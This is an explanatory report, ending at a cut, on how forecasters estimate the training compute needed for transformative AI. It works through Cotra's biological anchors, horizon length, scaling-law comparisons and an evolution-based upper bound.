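# Estimating the compute needed for transformative AI: biological analogies, selection effects, scaling and expert judgement, and how to combine them

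## What is being estimated, and in what unit

The compute requirement for transformative AI is the least computation needed to train an AI system that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, using the algorithms of a specified year. People estimate it mostly to help answer the harder question of when such a system will arrive. The best-known estimate is from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

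Why computation, rather than data or talent or ideas? Partly because it comes in units. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI trends, gave a better reason in a 2022 summary of Cotra's work: many of the methods behind modern neural networks had been around for decades, and they only became competitive once researchers could run them on far more hardware. By Epoch AI's count, compute had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, against a factor of 44 since 2012 for algorithmic efficiency. (The comparison flatters compute somewhat, since the 44 comes from image recognition alone.)

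### FLOP, and training as against running

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts a total, the way kilometres do. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a rate, like speed, and it describes a chip or a brain at work. Mixing up the two is easy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, do it in a footnote that counts training compute in operations per second. (Their survey of the field, for the research organisation RAND, is one that language models mostly drafted and people checked.)

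In this report, 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a chip sustained 1e15 FLOP/s, a hundred thousand of them would perform about 5e26 FLOP in 58 days, which is roughly the size of the largest publicly known training run.

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour, over an enormous number of examples. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it for lay readers as a massive amount of trial and error. Running the finished model, or inference, produces output without changing the parameters. In a plain neural network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2e11 FLOP to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. Learning from a token takes about three times as much compute, because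 training also requires calculating how to correct each parameter. Training that model on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2e24 FLOP, six trillion times the compute needed to produce a single token.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* mainly explains that the phrase means something far larger than the "4th industrial revolution" discussed in business.

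Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which leaves open what the system looks like. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said it could be a single program or a set of them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) direct concern mostly towards systems that resemble humans or are sufficiently general. A collection of specialised tools that don't resemble humans could also transform an economy.

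Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so nobody can check for it until those effects have occurred. Forecasters therefore substitute something more concrete, but their choices differ.

Karnofsky's version is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This leaves out jobs like nursing and plumbing, so it might take less compute than automating most jobs. But it might still take more than one would guess, because research includes many tasks where years pass before anyone learns whether an idea was good, and a model may need a lot of experience to learn from such slow feedback.

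Another substitute is economic growth, often a tenfold acceleration. But growth comes only after firms reorganise and people build things. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories which found that the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software may spread much faster, but the delay still doesn't depend on how much computation was used to train the model.

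The definition of the target can change forecast dates by decades. In their RAND survey, Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers polled in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the targets sound similar. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since Sarma and colleagues also report framing effects of ten to fifteen years within a single definition.

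Compute estimates have been much less sensitive to the definition of transformative AI. Epoch AI suspected in its summary that Cotra would have used the same biological starting points under somewhat different definitions. The methods are too coarse to distinguish a system that automates research from one that automates office work. It is therefore clearest to read a compute requirement as a claim about capability, in the sense Epoch AI used for its own interactive forecasting model, which defined transformative AI as AI that would bring about the change if people deployed it widely. How long deployment takes is a separate estimate.

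### Reading a distribution over log FLOP

The compute needed for transformative AI falls from year to year because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. Cotra estimated the requirement for 2020. Her estimate is of how much computation researchers would have needed if they had all the hardware they wanted and the necessary data and training environments, but only the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Cotra stressed that later years need their own distributions, with more probability on low amounts.

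Nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand how much compute transformative AI needs. A typical estimate multiplies the size of the model, the number of training examples and the length of each example. Any of these could be off by a factor of a hundred, and the errors multiply too. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so forecasters spread their probability over the logarithm of compute.

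Here is an invented distribution, which is nobody's actual view:

| Compute requirement, 2020 algorithms | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 1e27 FLOP | 10% | 10% |
| 1e27 to 1e30 | 20% | 30% |
| 1e30 to 1e33 | 30% | 60% |
| 1e33 to 1e36 | 20% | 80% |
| 1e36 to 1e39 | 10% | 90% |
| above 1e39 | 10% | 100% |

The cumulative column matters most. Its second row means that someone holding this view sees a 30% chance that 1e30 FLOP would be enough. The median, where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls two thirds of the way through the third row (20 of its 30 percentage points), which is 1e32 FLOP if the probability is spread evenly across the row. The tails are a 10% chance that less than 1e27 FLOP is enough and a 10% chance that even 1e39 FLOP is not.

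An ordinary average would be useless here because one remote possibility would dominate it. The last row alone contributes at least a tenth of 1e39, or 1e38, which is a million times the median. The median and the percentiles don't have this problem.

The table can be updated for a later year by shifting all its boundaries by the same amount. If methods become ten times as efficient, every boundary drops by one order of magnitude and the median moves from 1e32 to 1e31. This assumes that the efficiency gain is the same whatever the true requirement is, whereas Cotra, for one, set different limits on future algorithmic progress for different hypotheses.

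### How much computation developers have used so far

The whole history of AI fits into the first row of a table like that one. Cotra put AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II, at about 1e23 FLOP. The blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the same figure for GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the most advanced of 2020. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5e24. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but outsiders estimate that it took about 2e25.

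As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Larger runs may be missing from the list, because by October 2026 no published estimate had turned up for any of the closed frontier models released that year. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or one order of magnitude every 17 months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend has held, somebody has by now done a run of around 3e27 FLOP, though no one outside the laboratories has confirmed one.

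The compute figures for models with undisclosed training details also deserve some suspicion. When developers reveal too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill in a database, but the resulting figures are a poor basis for studying how performance depends on compute, because they were derived from performance.

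### From compute to dates

To turn a compute requirement into a date, forecasters estimate when someone could afford to meet it. Karnofsky reported that, as of 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Such a number is relevant to a date only because hardware gets cheaper, developers spend more, and algorithms improve. Epoch AI's interactive model also combines a compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of compute.

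The bookkeeping is easiest with effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(dollars spent) + log₁₀(FLOP per dollar) + log₁₀(algorithmic gain)

Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on one training run, a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP, and algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2020. Multiplying these numbers shows that the run is equivalent to 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In the invented table, the cumulative probability at 1e30 FLOP is 30%, so there is a 30% chance that the developer could train a transformative system. Repeating this calculation for every year gives a curve of probability against date.

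The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three, and that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these add an order of magnitude roughly every 2.6 years, so a requirement that is ten times too high makes the forecast about two and a half years too late. Once spending reaches the ceiling, the same error makes it about four years too late. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured, the delay is less than a year and a half, even before counting algorithmic progress.

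The method also assumes that computation is the bottleneck, as Karnofsky acknowledged. A developer with enough hardware still has to hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way to let the model attempt the important tasks a huge number of times, and the last of these might be prohibitively difficult. Cotra expected her model to put too much probability on the next few years, because of obstacles like regulation, and too little on the distant future, by when the field would probably have found other routes.

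### What training compute leaves out

In 2020 it was reasonable to measure a system by its training compute, because a language model answered immediately and its ability was largely fixed when training ended. Since 2024 developers have sold models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and on hard problems more reasoning tends to produce more correct answers. A system's ability now depends on both the compute used to train it and the compute it uses on each problem.

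If the same 100-billion-parameter model processes ten million tokens on one problem, it uses about 2e18 FLOP, far less than the 1.2e24 FLOP used to train it. But 600,000 such problems would use as much compute as training did, and a transformative system would presumably work on more problems than that.

Cotra first set the compute needed to run the model, near that of the human brain, and derived the training compute from it. But if a smaller or less thoroughly trained model can compensate by thinking for longer, the minimum training compute depends on how much compute is used to run the model. An estimate that ignores this trade-off will tend to be too high. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody knows how far extra thinking can substitute for training in the kind of work that would count as transformative.

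Training figures also omit the experiments and abandoned attempts before a final run. Epoch AI has tried to measure how much they omit for a few developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, by comparing their spending on research compute with the cost of their final runs. The comparison involves some guesswork, such as matching each period's spending to the models released a quarter later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five of the largest developers use for research, training and inference. The main reason to keep using training compute is that it has the longest record and the most estimates.

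### The kinds of estimate

Most of the estimates are bottom-up, meaning they are calculated from parts such as the size of the model, the amount of data and a rule connecting the two. Some of these start from a biological anchor, a quantity of computation or information found in nature, such as the brain's computing speed or the number of bytes in the human genome. Others instead extrapolate from trained models, whose errors shrink fairly regularly as compute grows.

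A different argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, and treats the computation that animal nervous systems performed along the way as a rough upper limit on the compute needed. This argument is subject to an observation selection effect, also called an anthropic effect. Only a planet where evolution produced intelligence has anyone on it to ask how hard that was, so evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks. Another approach is expert judgement, which means asking people who know the field and deciding how much to trust their answers.

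Turning these into one distribution takes four steps: making each estimate with its components shown, dating it (restating it for the algorithms of a common year), weighing it, and combining it with the rest. Dating has to come before combining because the compute required with 2020 algorithms and the compute required with 2026 algorithms are different quantities, and their average isn't an estimate of either.

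## How to estimate from the human brain and genome

The human brain shows that a fairly small physical system can do the kind of work a transformative AI would have to do, so it is a natural place to start an estimate. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, asked when computers would match the brain's processing power. Both recognised, however, that a fast computer is no use without the right program. In machine learning the program comes from training, so an estimate has to cover both the processing power needed to run a brain-like model and the amount of experience needed to train it.

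### The brain's computing speed

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. He framed the question this way because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods.

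The method Carlsmith trusted most was to count what the brain's parts do and estimate how many operations a computer would need to imitate them closely enough. The count starts with synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. According to figures Cotra took from his report, the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. That makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. If imitating each signal takes one to fifty operations, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith found plausible. He also considered the compute needed to imitate the process that determines whether each neuron fires, the changes involved in learning, and the brain's other cells and chemical signals. On balance, he thought the arguments for lower totals were stronger than those for higher ones.

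Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the retina, and scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina may be quite unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does.

Physics supplies a ceiling of sorts. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy budget limits how many bits it can erase each second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the requirement exceeds the resulting bound, though he didn't consider the argument airtight. (He also sketched a method based on how much information the brain's parts can send one another, but he hadn't vetted the figures.)

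He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's work, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. He warned that his experts weren't a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. These methods also can't find the true minimum, since a computer might do the same work with much less compute.

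Even so, hardware with enough raw speed to match a brain probably existed in 2020. The V100, a $10,000 chip, ran at about 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4e17 FLOP/s. But nobody had a program that could do what a brain does, and even with one, memory or data transfer might have limited the machine's performance.

### From a brain to a model

Cotra took 1e15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and 1e16 for a transformative model built with 2020 methods. The factor of ten allows for engineers being worse designers than natural selection. Part of her evidence came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. He briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

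Cotra uses FLOP per subjective second to compare models that run at different speeds. A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second. In her example, which Epoch AI repeats, a model does a thousand times as much computation per second as the brain but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, so it uses about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

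### The formula, term by term

For most of her estimates Cotra used one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP per subjective second, with a central value of 1e16. The model needs K·P^α data points, each H subjective seconds long, so it needs H·K·P^α subjective seconds of experience.

P is the number of parameters, which Cotra derived from F. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, which processes one input. She guessed that a transformative model would need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, and a few passes a second would keep up with both. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F at 1e16 could have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to keep the parameter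 count low because a smaller model needs less data. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives roughly 3e14 parameters.

K and α describe how the amount of data grows with the size of the model. Cotra estimated them in Part 2 of her report from theory and from experiments on existing networks. An example in Part 3 applies that estimate, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Because α is less than 1, the data grows more slowly than the model. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6.5e10 data points, or 22 per parameter, while one with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14, or two per parameter.

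H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in one data point, measured in subjective seconds. Epoch AI describes it roughly as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The effect of a change shows almost at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might not show for years when it is learning to run a company.

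Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to get good at a game, so Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model should be bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and F at 1e11. The formula then gives 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10, or about 2e25 FLOP. (Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but her answer is correct for 3e9.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, training would have cost about $200 million, so Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

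### The medians

Cotra couldn't settle on a single value for H, so she made three estimates for brain-sized neural networks, each with a different range of horizons. In two further estimates the genome sets the number of parameters, or the computation of a human lifetime replaces the formula altogether. (A sixth starts from the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history.)

| Starting point | Length of one data point | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms |
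|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 FLOP |
| Human lifetime | not used | 1e27 FLOP |

A later update against low amounts of compute raises the lifetime median to 1e28.

Multiplying central values gives larger numbers than those in the neural-network rows. The middle of the short range, on a logarithmic scale, is 32 seconds, and 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 is about 2e32, or 20 times the stated median. The same calculation gives about 2e35 for the medium horizon and 2e38 for the long one. The difference may well arise because Cotra combined whole distributions rather than central values, and with skewed distributions the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Epoch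 AI's summary gives slightly different medians, with 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one. None of these figures is accurate to better than an order of magnitude.

### Checking the short-horizon figure against a newer rule

Since 2020 many forecasters have replaced Cotra's data rule with a simpler one for language models, about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 3e14 parameters would then need 6e15 tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take 6 × 3e14 × 6e15, or about 1e31 FLOP, which is also Cotra's short-horizon median.

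The rule comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, cite the study's more general finding that the best model size for a given budget grows roughly as the square root of compute (an exponent of about 0.5). Compute is proportional to size times data, so the best amount of data must grow at the same rate as model size, which supports using a fixed number of tokens per parameter. But a model with 3e14 parameters is more than 4,000 times the size of Chinchilla, so using 20 tokens per parameter at that size is a long extrapolation.

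The match with Cotra's median is also partly luck. People read about three tokens a second, so 20 tokens per parameter amount to about 7 seconds of experience per parameter. The central values in Cotra's short-horizon estimate amount to about 70 seconds, or roughly two data points of 32 seconds each. The token rule is therefore near the bottom of her short range, and it agrees with her median only because that median is so far below the product of her central values. The result is best read as an estimate for one case, a brain-sized model that can learn everything it needs by predicting the next token.

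### The genome as a parameter count

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to store because it is one of four letters, so the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. Evolution therefore searched among short sets of instructions for building large brains rather than among all possible large brains, and perhaps engineers could do something similar.

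To turn this into an estimate, Cotra kept F at 1e16 and used the same data rule, but set P to 7.5e8, or one parameter per byte. She made the horizon long because natural selection took about a generation to test a genome. Epoch AI adds that feedback on a genome's fitness is sparse, so this anchor has no short-horizon version. The genome has about 400,000 times fewer bytes than Cotra's neural network has parameters, which accounts for most of the drop in the median from 1e38 FLOP for the long-horizon neural network anchor to 3e33 for the genome anchor.

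Taken literally, the estimate requires researchers to build a model that performs over ten million FLOP per parameter every second, while ordinary networks perform at most a thousand. Cotra doubted that they could do this quickly, because a design that saved so much training compute would probably be in use already. Researchers might also have to learn how the genome codes for a brain, and even then, existing training methods might not find a good recipe among the compact ones.

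She had more sympathy for a looser reading, in which the genome only limits how much a model has to learn from long experience. An ordinary large network would pick up most of its knowledge from short data points, and it would need about as many long ones as the genome has bytes. But she thought there was evidence against this version as well. Mice have genomes about as large as ours. If a mouse-like model could learn to learn video games from one hour-long data point per byte, training it would take 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8, or about 2.7e23 FLOP, which would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build models that learn complex new skills within minutes, without success, and at that price they should have succeeded. (The argument depends on what models could do in 2020, so its force changes as models do.)

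The genome's size in bytes may also be the wrong thing to count, because only some of the genome concerns the brain, and a byte of DNA may do more or less than a trained parameter. Cotra acknowledged that a careful version would have to deal with both points. She centred her estimate on the raw byte count and allowed for an error of three orders of magnitude either way.

### A lifetime of computation

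For the lifetime anchor, Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP in that time. This is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, so if engineers could make a model learn as efficiently as a child does, transformative AI would already have been affordable in 2020.

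Cotra considered this implausible and added three orders of magnitude, which gives 1e27. Her most concrete reason was how much data existing models had needed. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on about 10,000. All three systems fell well short of transformative. Evolution may also have given babies an innate feel for faces, grammar and the behaviour of objects, which engineers would have to supply.

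Her other reasons are more abstract. First, she made the model ten times larger, and that factor counts twice in the formula because a larger model also needs more data. She therefore thought an estimate that skips the formula should shift by more than a factor of ten. Second, a lifetime of learning is more like making a device than running it, and engineers seem to do worse at making things, at least in Christiano's comparison.

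Cotra called her choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary and put a very wide distribution around it, with a long tail towards higher values. Later measurements offer a rough check. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated the learning curves of networks playing Dota 2 to an infinitely large network, which would presumably learn from the least data. They estimated that a person would need 100 to 1,000 times less play to reach the same level. For StarPilot, a simple shooting game, the factor was about 10,000. They point out that the comparison favours people, who already know how to see, while the networks start from nothing. Networks first trained on other data should do better. Still, Cotra's factor of 1,000 is in the middle of the range from 100 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale.

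Cotra could see two ways for the lifetime anchor to be right. A model might need at least a thousand times less computation per second than the brain and learn from data points a few seconds long, or a brain-sized model might learn from far less data than any existing trend suggests. She found neither likely, because a model that small would have to be much better designed than the brain, and she knew of no plausible way for learning to improve so quickly.

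### How long is one data point?

The three neural-network estimates differ only in H, yet their medians span seven orders of magnitude. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and found every value from one second to several years plausible.

Short horizons are enough for a good deal of useful work. One of Cotra's examples is customer service, where a developer could train a model on internet text, then on call transcripts, and then on people's ratings of its answers. Calls last a few minutes, and the model gets feedback within a word or so on most of what it has to learn, such as how to produce sensible English. She thought this kind of training could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or at least make it much more efficient.

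Her argument for long horizons is about learning on the job. A model that transforms the economy by itself would have to pick up new skills and new fields about as quickly as people do. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, is nowhere near that efficient: AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play, whereas professional players take a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write a much better algorithm by hand. If they can't, training has to produce a model that has its own way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution seems to have given animals this ability over hundreds of millions of generations, most of them months or years long. To find out which of two similar models is the better learner, a developer might have to watch both of them learn for about as long as that. (Nobody could wait a year for each data point, so the model would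 have to run much faster than a person.)

But Cotra also listed ways around the problem. People can reward a model now for behaviour that will pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn the short steps that make up a long chain of reasoning. Some skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of addition do. OpenAI's Dota 2 system is a mildly encouraging example. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

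If training needs a mixture of horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra worked out a simple model with horizons from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the training data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. We can only guess q, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the average data point from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, a factor of about 150,000.

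Cotra expected the methods for avoiding long horizons to be more practical by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. H should therefore shrink over time, like the other training requirements. Her model left out this decline, although she said a more accurate version would include it.

### What reinforcement learning experiments show about the formula

Cotra based her data rule mostly on existing kinds of training, but a transformative model might need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trying things and getting rewards. Hilton and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning scales, and part of their work directly tests the horizon term.

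They trained small networks to label handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They artificially lengthened the horizon by having the algorithm credit each reward to a longer and longer stretch of earlier actions, although only the latest action had earned it. The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly as a + b·h, where h is the horizon and a and b are constants for a given network. In Cotra's formula, the amount of experience needed is proportional to the horizon. The two formulas agree when h is large. When h is small, a makes up most of the total, so lengthening the horizon increases the number of examples needed by a smaller factor than her formula implies.

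Labelling digits is a very artificial test, because each digit is unrelated to the one before it and the network never has to explore. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether realistic tasks ever reach the point where the fixed part stops mattering.

The differences between tasks are a bigger problem for the estimate. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on MNIST with the shortest horizon. An earlier study of generative models, cited by Hilton and colleagues, found a factor of about 20 between images and text. The factor of 2,000 is larger than the span of any one of Cotra's three horizon ranges, so a coefficient measured on language could be wrong by several orders of magnitude for a system that learns mainly by trial and error.

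One reply is that effective horizon length already covers this. Cotra meant the term to include rare and noisy rewards as well as delayed ones, and Hilton and colleagues regard their horizon result as support for her analysis, with a refinement. They think longer horizons could plausibly explain much of the variation between tasks. This defends the formula, but it doesn't help anyone choose H. In the discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, one participant thought that data probably does grow in proportion to parameters, but that the coefficient would still be hard to estimate. One can estimate it by running scaling experiments on the task that matters, which take a lot of work and are easy to get wrong, or by reasoning about how long the task's feedback takes. For a transformative task, Cotra could only do the latter.

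The exponent α in Cotra's formula also matters, because the extrapolation is long. For a model 100,000 times the size of those used to fit the rule, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data needed by ten. Hilton and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to a power x between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task. Since α is 1/x − 1, their range corresponds to an α between about 0.25 and 1.5. They advise against taking their exponents literally, and suggest that careful measurement might give an x of 0.5 for every task, which would make α equal to 1.

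### Parameters and synapses

Cotra got her figure of 3e14 parameters from F and from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. The figure is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but it mostly doesn't depend on assuming that a parameter is a kind of synapse. The exception is one of her arguments for the number of passes per second, which does rely on that analogy.

The result depends heavily on that ratio, which varies a lot with the design. Image-processing networks reuse each parameter many times per pass, and mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters. Cotra's plausible range for the ratio spans four orders of magnitude. Since P enters the formula to the power of 0.8, the resulting range for training compute spans a little over three orders of magnitude.

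Forecasters may be able to do without the parameter count. Hilton and colleagues suggest that FLOP per forward pass may be a better measure of size when designs differ a lot. In their video-game experiments, the scaling laws for widening and deepening a network seemed quite different when they measured size in parameters, and much more similar when they measured it in FLOP. Most of this discrepancy arose because they had left one large layer out of some of the counts. A rule relating the amount of data to FLOP would let a forecaster estimate the data from the brain's computing speed, without asking what in a network corresponds to a synapse.

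Cotra also compared models with animals. On her assumptions, the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she didn't see an obvious conflict with what people observed. But this is a weak test, because it's hard to compare a language model's command of English with a bee's ability to find its way home.

### The penalty relative to nature

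The factor of ten between the brain and the model enters the estimate through both F and P, so an error of one order of magnitude in that factor becomes an error of nearly two in training compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, rejects biological starting points altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes a narrower objection from David Schneider-Joseph's comment on the blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He says Cotra judged human designs to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. (She shifted the model's computing speed by one order of magnitude, but his point doesn't depend on the size.) He objects that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine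 learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

This matters because Cotra treated the result as the requirement for 2020 and then lowered it for every later year. Somebody making the same comparisons in 2000 would have got about the same penalty but started lowering the requirement 20 years sooner. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, their requirement for any later year would be 100 to 1,000 times lower than hers, for no good reason. Astral Codex Ten asked readers who had worked more closely with the forecast whether everyone had missed this.

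Cotra's report supports a partial answer to this objection. The data rule, the ratio of computation to parameters and the fact that GPT-3 needed a hundred lifetimes of reading all come from networks of about 2020, so it makes sense to discount those parts of the estimate for later progress. The objection still holds for the penalty on F, and for the comparison with manufacturing that helped to justify the three orders of magnitude in the lifetime anchor, because the comparisons with kidneys and leaves don't fix the year in which the discount should begin. A forecaster who discounts the whole estimate from 2020 onwards should therefore allow for an extra error of two or three orders of magnitude in the neural-network figures.

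## How to estimate from evolution, and correct for the fact that we exist to ask

The brain and genome estimates start from things evolution had already produced. The evolution anchor uses the computation it took to produce them as a rough ceiling on the compute requirement. Because of the observation selection effect, the true ceiling could be much higher.

### Counting the computation

Cotra multiplied a length of time by a rate. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. In round numbers that is 1e16 seconds. For the rate, she supposed that our average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP/s, and that about 1e21 of them were alive at any time. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP/s, so the total is

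1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The result doesn't depend much on choosing nematodes. Seven billion human brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform about 7e24 FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the nematodes, and for most of our history there were far fewer people.

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a philosophy paper on what evolution can tell us about AI, had counted neurons instead. They multiplied 1e19 insects by a fruit fly's 1e5 neurons, then added an order of magnitude for all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons alive at once. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity within one year would take a computer running at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s.

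These are rates, and a year has about 3e7 seconds, so the totals are 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The one-year deadline doesn't affect the total, since a slower computer would just run for longer. The calculation is easier to check in neuron-seconds. A billion years is about 3e16 seconds, so 1e25 neurons add up to 3e41 neuron-seconds. Multiplying this by the FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one second gives the total.

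| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, treating systems of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3e44 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2e6 | 4e47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments | 1e9 to 1e10 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

The last row matches the top of the published range, but the first row doesn't match the bottom. A total of 3e41 FLOP in one year is 1e34 FLOP/s, a thousand times Shulman and Bostrom's 1e31. To get 1e31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second. They describe the high-level models as needing two to three orders of magnitude less compute than the simple ones, and perhaps they subtracted the three orders twice.

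Correcting the error slightly strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century wouldn't be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach about 1e31 FLOP/s after a century, which matches the printed lower end but is three orders of magnitude below the corrected one.

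After the correction, their range begins just above Cotra's 1e41. Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain helps to judge the upper end. With nearly 1e11 neurons, that is about 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, which would put the total at 3e45 FLOP. Insect neurons should need less compute, because human neurons have unusually many synapses. So 1e41 to 1e45 FLOP covers the reasonable ways of counting, and the bottom two rows of the table look far too high.

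### What an engineer could leave out

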